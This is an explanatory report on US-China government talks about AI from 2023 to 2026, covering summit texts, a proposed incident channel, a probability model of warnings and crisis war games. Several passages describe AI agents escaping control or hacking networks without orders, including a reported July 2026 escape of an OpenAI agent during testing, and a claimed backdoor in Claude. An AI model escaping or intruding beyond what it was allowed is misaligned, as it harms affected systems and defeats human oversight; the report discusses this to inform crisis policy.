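# Can AI talks between the United States and China stabilise relations?

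## What are the U.S.-China AI talks, and what have they agreed?

The U.S.-China AI talks are conversations between the American and Chinese governments about the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start them in November 2023. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024, and then the talks lapsed. President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in 2026, and that September their governments announced a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

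Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and each government treats its position in AI as a matter of national security. Officials therefore have reason to talk, but also to be careful about what they say. The talks described here are official contacts, which diplomats call Track I. Scientists, former officials and other experts from the two countries also hold Track II meetings, in which they have no authority to commit anyone.

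### Dialogue, incident channel and hotline

A standing dialogue is a series of government talks held on a regular schedule, whether or not there is a crisis to manage or a deal to sign. Much of the work is slow and dull, such as going through definitions, testing methods, and who is responsible for what in the other government. An incident channel is an agreed way to tell the other government about a serious AI failure or an AI-enabled attack, and it may go unused for years. A hotline is a direct link between leaders or militaries for urgent messages in a crisis, when one side may already be considering force.

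A hypothetical case shows how an incident channel, a hotline and a standing dialogue fit together. Suppose an American company's AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) starts breaking into Chinese hospital networks without being told to. An official in Washington could use the incident channel to warn a counterpart in Beijing that the intrusion is an accident and explain how to block it. If Chinese commanders had already mistaken the intrusion for the start of an attack and put forces on alert, the two countries' leaders or defence chiefs would need the hotline. Officials could have used the standing dialogue months earlier to agree on which failures deserve a warning and what a warning should contain. Without those earlier meetings, the official in Beijing would have little besides the caller's word for judging whether the warning was true.

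Press coverage often confuses the incident channel with the hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened the new incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Both governments called it a "bilateral communication channel". In September 2026, the two militaries promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which comes closer to a hotline.

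### What counts as stabilising

Frequent meetings are weak evidence that a relationship is stable, because two governments can meet often and still frighten each other. Talks stabilise a relationship if they pass three tests.

One sign that the talks are stabilising relations would be that they continue when the two governments fall out over something else, such as Taiwan or tariffs. This is the easiest sign to check, because it depends only on whether officials still meet. Another is that, after a year of meetings, officials on each side should be better able to predict what the other will do, for instance whether it will give warning of a runaway system and who will give it. The last is that officials should become less quick to assume the most hostile explanation when something ambiguous happens. Outsiders can seldom observe this directly and have to infer it from how governments respond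 to particular events.

Talks might last for years because the participants avoid every subject that matters, but such talks would not make either side easier to predict. Stabilising relations also does not require the two sides to like or trust each other. Mistrust is the belief that the other side would exploit cooperation if it could. If that belief is correct, talks that dispelled it would leave the trusting side worse off.

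### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

Biden and Xi met near Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, after a period of poor relations. China had broken off several military contacts in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. At the meeting, the leaders restored military communication and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. They made no pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, although some press reports had predicted one.

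The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round, and none took place while Biden was in office.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, attributes the failure to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad, in this case mainly advanced AI chips). Both governments' public accounts of the talks fit this explanation. American officials said they had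 raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions.

Beijing saw a U.S. government that was trying to hold back Chinese AI while asking for China's help in making AI safe, and it judged the request in that light. Chinese officials practised linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on concessions or conduct in another. American officials refused it. According to Carnegie, the idea of a "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, failed in 2024, and Washington should reject it again in 2026.

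Accounts also differ on what the Geneva meeting was about. According to Carnegie, the American agenda was extreme risk from the most advanced systems. Others have described the subject as military AI, particularly keeping machines away from nuclear launch decisions. Without a joint statement, the public record doesn't settle the question, which affects how to judge the meeting. The statement that followed in Lima six months later looks like a delayed result of Geneva if the subject was military AI, but if it was frontier risk, Geneva produced nothing and the Lima statement had a different origin.

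In Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment doesn't cover early-warning systems, software that advises commanders on targets, or any conventional weapons, and it has no provision for checking compliance. Unlike a November 2026 understanding on military AI, however, it appears in both governments' published accounts of the meeting.

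### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. AI got less attention than many people had expected. Briefs' *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026) reported that Trump told journalists on the plane that he and Chinese officials had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", which he called "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". He did not say what the guardrails were. Officials said on background that the two governments were considering recurring talks on AI risk, but The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text. The leaders had discussed autonomous weapons and the misuse of models only in outline.

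The two governments then described the result differently. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that China had announced a bilateral AI dialogue as an outcome of the summit, with no time frame, and that the United States had not yet issued a similar statement. Washington had put nothing in writing, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken about a new AI dialogue on CNBC that same week, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

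CSIS also noted that Trump, when asked whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, said that he had and that Xi had responded by talking about American attacks. This matters for any incident channel because both governments know they hack each other, and an official who received a warning about a rogue AI intrusion would have to read it with that in mind.

*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina, describes the promise of the newly announced channels as uncertain. By 21 July, Reuters had reported a plan for follow-up AI talks shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, though the dates were still open, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

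### New York, September 2026

The talks took place in New York on the weekend before the summit, as part of a round of trade negotiations. He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" at the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two countries had held separate AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. The rest of the agenda covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of a trade arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur. Bessent worked on the incident channel for the American side that weekend, according to Berkowitz.

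Little is public about what the officials said about AI. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, described the consultations as a whole as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase diplomats use for meetings of very different quality.

The setting of the AI talks may prove more important than their content. Geneva was a free-standing meeting, and when it went badly, nothing obliged either government to arrange another. The trade consultations had reached their eighth round, and both governments have strong commercial reasons to hold a ninth, so an AI item on that agenda gets a date almost automatically. But if a tariff dispute ends the trade talks, the AI exchange has no other forum, and a negotiator who wants something on chips or soybeans could use the AI item as leverage. The arrangement therefore helps the AI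 talks continue in ordinary times but makes them more vulnerable in the kind of quarrel that the test of survival is about.

### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House released a fact sheet of outcomes late on the 25th, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, in which AI comes seventh. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the AI passages from both documents together, each three sentences long.

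| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

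The passages are so alike that officials must have worked from a shared draft. The differences are therefore probably deliberate, or at least both governments accepted them.

In most writing on AI, "super intelligence" means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human being, but the American government now uses it in documents as the name for AI. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". Four days after the summit, he signed an executive order replacing the old term, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced. So far as anyone has said, an "SI incident" therefore means the same thing as an "AI incident".

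The White House stated that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and Chinese state media kept writing "AI" afterwards. Perhaps Chinese officials raised no objection to an American word in an American document, and the White House counted that as agreement. The discrepancy is trivial in itself, but it lets readers check an American statement about what China accepted against what China then published.

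A meeting in mid-November would satisfy both "by November" and "in November" on any ordinary reading, though the American wording would also have allowed one in October. The documents' shared omissions are a larger problem. Neither defines "exchange", which could mean a session of experts, a conversation between ministers, or a few minutes between the presidents. Neither specifies how often the dialogue would take place after that next exchange, who would lead it, or whether it covers military AI. "Incident" is also undefined, and Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other.

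In September, the governments announced only an intention to have a standing dialogue. A standing dialogue, as defined above, has a regular schedule, and the published schedule had one entry.

At the summit, the two militaries also promised to finish, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The Chinese list presents this promise separately from the eight outcomes. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups were important because they could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI.

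### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the dialogue on 10 November, at a gala dinner of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the Reuters report of his speech. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

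The part about testing goes further than anything in the September documents, which mention only exchanging "views". Engineers can compare methods for testing models, and a government that learns how the other side tests its models learns something about what that side fears and what it would notice. If officials exchanged such methods regularly, the predictability test could be applied to something concrete. However, Bessent presented this as an expectation, and no Chinese official has publicly promised it.

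Bessent also said that "we should harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China" and that their interests would not always coincide. The larger theme of the evening was trade. Bessent said that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple" (prepared text, summarised in Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, replied that the two countries "stand to gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation" (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026).

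The English-language service of China's state news agency gave a warmer account of the speech. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported the new dialogue on artificial intelligence, the shared risks and the wish to prevent misunderstandings. They left out the warning against illusions, the testing of models and the alert channel. Omitting the warning would be expected of an agency whose job that week was to prepare a friendly summit. The other omissions are harder to explain, because China itself had announced the channel six weeks before, though the article may just have been short.

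The two governments differ in a similar way over the phrase they both use for the whole relationship. In May the White House wrote of "strategic stability" on the basis of "fairness and reciprocity". In September the Chinese list was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and in November Bessent spoke of "balance and reciprocity". In Chinese diplomatic usage, "respect" includes respect for what Beijing calls its core interests, Taiwan first among them. Bessent uses "balance" to refer to the trade deficit.

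### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three days earlier, the U.S. Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not define it. BigGo is a small financial news site, so the phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves some caution, but it fits how Trump had talked all year. He spoke of "standard" guardrails in May, was reluctant about new ones in September, and spoke of "minimum" ones in November, without listing them on any of these occasions.

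On the same day, Trump told the APEC meeting that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) drew the same contrast. Rejecting worldwide rules does not strictly contradict accepting a few bilateral precautions, and a government that believes it is ahead has obvious reasons to prefer the bilateral approach. Chinese officials, who have long wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, would view that preference less favourably. The public has no way of telling how low the minimum is.

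The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the trip's major achievements included a more specific agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is accurate, it goes well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

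How far Bessent's position goes beyond the Lima agreement depends on which of his statements one takes. "Any military decisions" would cover a great deal, including an air-defence battery that has only seconds to fire. He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That last version would restrict very little, since it is hard to picture a state launching a major operation with no human involved. It is also weaker than the wording in Lima, where the leaders spoke of human *control*, because a person who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

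The Chinese readout does not confirm an agreement of this kind. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the agency's Russian-language version, gives AI a single sentence among Xi's remarks. Xi said that China and the United States should step up contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence does not mention weapons or armed forces, or indicate that Trump agreed. By contrast, a passage a few paragraphs earlier, which also appears in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), explicitly reports that the two sides "agreed to map out an action plan" for their relationship.

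Bessent may have turned Xi's general statement that AI must stay under human control, which covers armies along with everything else, into a specifically military commitment. Or the presidents did agree on military use in conversation and Beijing chose not to publicise it, perhaps to keep its options open in other negotiations on autonomous weapons. The first explanation seems likelier, given the earlier episode over the name "super intelligence", but the evidence is thin either way. In practice, the Lima statement remains the two governments' firmest agreement on military AI, because both of them published it. Only the U.S. side has described any later understanding, and it gave three different versions in one interview, so Chinese planners have little to rely on.

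The two governments remain far apart. In the same interview, Bessent insisted that the understanding on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, then said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. The Russian-language readout follows its sentence on AI immediately with Xi's warning that the American side must act correctly on Taiwan if it wants to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship.

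### The November exchange and the Miami summit

Both September documents had promised another exchange in or by November. Whether it happened depends on whether the presidents' own meeting counts. On 17 November the session had not yet taken place, and public statements did not say who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. A September report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, relayed by IANS, had assumed that the leaders' meeting was the exchange the White House meant. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

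No public report up to 5 December shows a separate meeting of experts in November. One may have taken place quietly, since governments don't announce every meeting of officials. On 23 November the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), about how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the channel. If the conversation in Shenzhen was the only exchange in November, then officials have met just once under Trump to discuss AI, in New York, and the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected has yet to begin. Two presidents cannot do that work themselves at a summit that also has to cover tariffs, Taiwan and Iran.

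A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi should follow in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. According to the Chinese list of September, each president intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. On 5 December Trump said that Xi would come, according to *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a report by the Russian agency RIA Novosti that cites only Trump for the statement.

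The known agenda for the two presidents in Miami is trade. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, expected them to deal with the tariff cuts on some $30 billion of imports and with the trade truce, which Sedensky described as fragile and due to expire in January. BigGo Finance had reported after Shenzhen that the two sides had already agreed to continue the truce, so accounts conflict on how much remains to be settled. What Chinese officials called the first AI exchange took place within the same trade consultations. A breakdown over tariffs this winter would be the first real test of whether that exchange can survive a dispute over another issue.

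## How could a standing AI channel make relations more predictable?

The public record shows only one meeting between US and Chinese officials on AI under Trump. Advocates of regular meetings and a working incident channel give several reasons for them, and each rests on a different assumption. Some would hold even if Washington and Beijing stayed deeply hostile, while others require more candour than either government has shown.

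The idea of an incident channel predates the 2026 talks. Ruhl (2024) argued for one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, less than three weeks after the Geneva meeting. The idea also appeals to people who want no limits on American AI companies. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns against letting talks move towards enforceable limits, but supports crisis channels because they would not constrain American development.

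### Talking without trust

R. David Edelman, who studies technology and national security at MIT and Brookings, has spent seven years in unofficial AI talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said those talks happen in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He thought the same was true of the two presidents, and that they have to discuss AI even if they don't trust each other.

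One interest he named was keeping AI capabilities away from non-state groups that might use them for hacking or biological weapons. If a criminal group used a stolen model to attack banks in both countries, for example, each government would benefit if the other stopped it, even if they distrusted each other's intentions. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes a similar argument from James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do.

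Chinese writers describe the danger in much the same way. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It added that only China and the United States could lead other countries in finding a way to manage the risk, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Two weeks before the Beijing summit, three American researchers went to China to discuss loss of control as a shared risk (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, *Ahead of Beijing*, 2026).

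Xiao Qian, Edelman's counterpart at Tsinghua, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence" as well as shared interest. This is compatible with Edelman's position, because a common danger may be enough to get officials to meet, but they need some confidence in each other before they say anything useful.

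Shared interest is also lacking in the case that worries people most. If a government's AI agent damages the other country's networks, that government wants the other side to believe it was an accident, whether the agent escaped or the government released it on purpose.

### Telling an accident from an attack

Much of Xiao's argument for a channel concerns such ambiguous events. A false warning from an AI system, or an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network without orders, could easily look like a hostile act. Governments that distrust each other may have little time or information to work out what happened, so an accident could provoke retaliation.

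Xiao mentions a milder case. China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude. "Backdoor" usually implies that somebody put the weakness there deliberately. Most security flaws are mistakes, but an outsider examining a program's code or behaviour may be unable to tell whether a flaw was deliberate.

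An incident channel would give the responsible government a quick way to explain what happened. EconoTimes reported that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. To do that, a government must first know that one of its country's systems has failed, and it will often need a company to tell it. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments hold the authority to manage a crisis. Xiao also cites the July 2026 escape of an OpenAI agent during testing, which began inside a company. Once officials know about a failure, they must be willing to admit it before the other side has settled on a response.

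Even a prompt and truthful warning helps only if the government that receives it has grounds to believe it.

### The arithmetic of notice and silence

A simple calculation shows how much a warning could change. Suppose an AI-driven intrusion from the United States has damaged a Chinese power grid, and analysts in Beijing judge it 50% likely to be deliberate. Suppose also that Washington reports 80% of real accidents through the channel, and that when it attacks on purpose it sends a false accident notice 20% of the time. These figures are invented, since nobody has a record from which to estimate them. Out of a hundred such intrusions, Beijing would see the following:

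| | Notice arrives | No notice arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Deliberate attacks | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Share that are deliberate | 20% | 80% | 50% |

Fifty of the hundred intrusions come with a notice, and only ten of those are attacks. A notice therefore lowers the estimate that the intrusion was deliberate from 50% to 20%. In the notation of probability, this is Bayes' rule:

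P(deliberate, given a notice) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

The same rule raises the estimate to 80% when no notice arrives. Silence gives Beijing a reason for suspicion only when a channel exists, because without one nobody would expect a message.

Beijing's average suspicion stays at 50%, because half of the intrusions now look 20% likely to be deliberate and half look 80% likely. But its judgements become more accurate. If Beijing always acted on the likelier explanation, it would misjudge 20 incidents in 100, compared with 50 if it had guessed without a channel. Ten of those 20 errors would still be accidents that Beijing treated as attacks because it received no notice.

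All of this depends on attackers sending notices less often than the victims of accidents do. If Washington sent a false notice with 80% of its attacks, the same message would accompany 40 attacks and 40 accidents, and the estimate would stay at 50% whether or not a notice arrived. Theories of credible signals address what might deter an attacker from sending a false notice.

A channel can also do harm if the two sides have different ideas of how well it works. Suppose American companies are slow to tell their government about failures, so that Washington reports only 30% of accidents. Then 40 of the 75 incidents without a notice would be attacks, or 53%. But if Beijing still assumed that Washington reported 80% of accidents, it would put the chance of an attack at 80% when it received no notice. In those cases Beijing would judge better without the channel. This is a reason to worry about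 the channel announced in September, because EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about what would happen after an alert.

A notice would also do less to reassure analysts during a confrontation over Taiwan. If they began 90% sure that the intrusion was deliberate, the same notice would lower their estimate only to 69%.

### What crisis exercises have tested

Exercises could show whether officials would use such a channel and believe what came through it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", which the American research organisation RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In all, 50 people took part, including current and former American officials and RAND analysts. They played members of the National Security Council committee that advises the president in a crisis.

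Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through networks worldwide.

In every run the players discussed who was responsible, because their response depended on it. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and the United States would have to forestall China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards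 more aggressive choices. The exercise therefore supports Xiao's point that much can depend on a single judgement made under pressure.

It gives weaker support to the claim that a channel would improve the judgement. Players in all four runs said that a back channel to China, set up in advance, would help. But they wanted it for coordinating a response in the second turn, after the scenario had told them who the culprit was. To find out who was responsible, they asked for better technical analysis. Nobody played the Chinese government or had to decide whether to believe a Chinese denial. Participants in one run also pointed out that a rogue agent of this kind would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications.

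*Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise, held in April 2025, in which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, gave participants ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a July exercise in which CSIS took members of two House committees and their staff through a Taiwan crisis. The lawmakers had to choose responses to AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

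Americans and Chinese have role-played military AI incidents together, but only in unofficial talks some years ago. A former senior American official described to DefenseScoop (2024) a scenario in which a weapon hits another country's aircraft and kills the pilot, with the countries renamed "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land". The exercise was meant to show participants that broad principles would not help their militaries in a real situation.

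No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put American and Chinese players at the two ends of an AI incident channel, so this part of the case is untested. Such an exercise would be cheap by the standards of diplomacy. Xiao has proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises, according to the same newsletter article that summarised CICIR's essay.

### Correcting false beliefs about the other side's AI

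Governments also misjudge each other when nothing has gone wrong. An official who believes the other side is racing ahead without precautions has a reason to race too. If that belief is false, regular talks could correct it.

In another RAND exercise, such beliefs shaped how players responded to China. The companion report *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Players received intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) within 12 months. They had to judge whether this timetable was technically plausible. Players who thought whoever got there first would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an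 understanding with China.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that beliefs about safety practice are easier to correct now than at the time of the Geneva meeting, because China has more safety work to show. He points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. Singer wants the governments to start with testing methods, such as how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness.

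He also thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. He wants American companies to help officials decide what they can safely say, while officials keep the companies' own interests in mind.

This mechanism works only if the other side's engineers can disprove the false beliefs. A Chinese team could demonstrate a test for biological risk and let American engineers run it themselves, but it could not show that no secret programme exists. Talks can also reduce mistrust only where it is mistaken. If China really were spending $200 billion on a crash programme, accurate information would rightly make American officials more worried.

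The exchange also has to run in both directions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose views the newsletter article also summarises, supports sharing evaluation methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that Washington had designed alone. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials have recommended the talks partly to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials, who can read it too, a reason to say less.

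Officials' talks are also probably not the main way either government learns about the other. In May, Bessent called the Chinese "substantially behind", in an interview that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* quotes at length. Some weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, and Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had come to American ones. The release changed opinions there without any diplomacy. A published model shows outsiders what it can do, but much less about how a laboratory tests its systems or who in government would hear about a failure. Officials would have more to teach each other on those subjects.

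### Officials who know each other before a crisis

An official who receives an alarming message will probably handle it better after having worked with the sender. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), all of the Institute for Security and Technology, make this argument in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Through regular contact, the official can learn which office the sender works in, whether that office usually has good information, and what the sender's technical terms mean.

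Agreeing on terms alone can take years. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), records 14 rounds of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks since October 2019 and three reports on AI terminology. Officials who had never agreed on what "loss of control" means would struggle to do so during an incident.

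Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and blamed the mismatch between the two delegations on poor preparation. He proposes diplomatic groundwork so that both delegations know the purpose of the meeting beforehand.

The benefit of officials knowing each other lasts only as long as they stay in their posts or pass on what they have learned. The administration that sent the American delegation to Geneva left office eight months later. In 2026 the Treasury took over the American side as part of trade talks, so any relationships formed in Geneva were probably of little use. The officials who meet must also be close to those who would act in an emergency. A trade negotiator who knows a Chinese counterpart well may have no part in deciding how the armed forces respond to an intrusion.

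Xiao's proposal addresses some of this by assigning the contact role to an office. She suggests that relevant agencies start by naming emergency contact points for AI, which could grow into a fuller system for crisis communication. This is a confidence-building measure, a step that makes intentions clearer without limiting any technology, and it requires very little of either side.

### A date in the calendar

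When meetings are already scheduled, neither government has to propose talks after a quarrel and risk looking weak at home. Ministries also have to prepare for each meeting, which means that somebody has to decide what the government's position is.

The stronger argument is that if both sides value the next meeting, each has something to lose by lying at this one or refusing to explain an incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can keep talks on shared risks going when meetings are regular, the subject stays narrow, and both sides see practical or strategic value in attending. They recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' experience with their agreement on military safety at sea.

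A regular schedule also helps keep talks from being judged too early. Hass says progress in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks has been "jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing followed by sudden improvements. If Hass's experience carries over to officials, one unproductive round in Geneva is little guide to what a fifth might have produced. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has likewise written in Arab News that there is no substitute for direct dialogue between governments, "even if it is quite modest at first".

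The case for a standing AI channel is weakest in its assumption that both sides value the meetings about equally. If Beijing wanted them much more than Washington did, Washington could threaten to cancel them to win a concession on another issue. Beijing could equally do the same if Washington wanted them more.

Scheduling a dialogue doesn't reliably restrain behaviour either. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. The presidents still met and discussed AI, which suggests that both governments valued the meeting, but Washington did not value it enough to delay the controls by a week.

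### AI as a cooperative subject, on the model of climate

Some Chinese writers hope that AI talks will also help the wider relationship. For years, the two governments worked together on climate change while they quarrelled over trade and security. This gave officials on each side a professional interest in staying in contact, and gave leaders at least one subject on which they could report agreement. AI safety might now play the same role. Just before the May summit, the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge the two countries shared.

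Geopolitechs sees this idea in how China staffed the Geneva meeting. Diplomats led the delegation, and the science ministry and other technical agencies supported them. Geopolitechs concludes that Beijing treated the AI dialogue much like past climate dialogues, as both technical work and a "cooperation pillar" for the whole relationship. The Americans came to manage particular risks. The composition of a delegation is indirect evidence of a government's motives, but this difference in aims fits the two sides' complaints about each other afterwards.

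Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, argues in their joint collection that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. They could cooperate on using AI to forecast disasters or give early warning of epidemics, and he expects this to bring "a modest improvement" in overall relations.

AI can play that role only if neither government treats it as the main thing they are competing for. Climate policy came closer to meeting this condition. A Chinese power station that burns less coal benefits Americans without weakening their armed forces, whereas a better Chinese AI model may threaten both American companies and military planners. In a Fox News interview quoted by Geopolitechs, Trump said it was "a little hard" to call for guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

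A subject is suitable for cooperation only if the governments also keep talking about it when they want to punish each other. Even climate did not meet this condition in 2022, when China suspended climate talks with the United States over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

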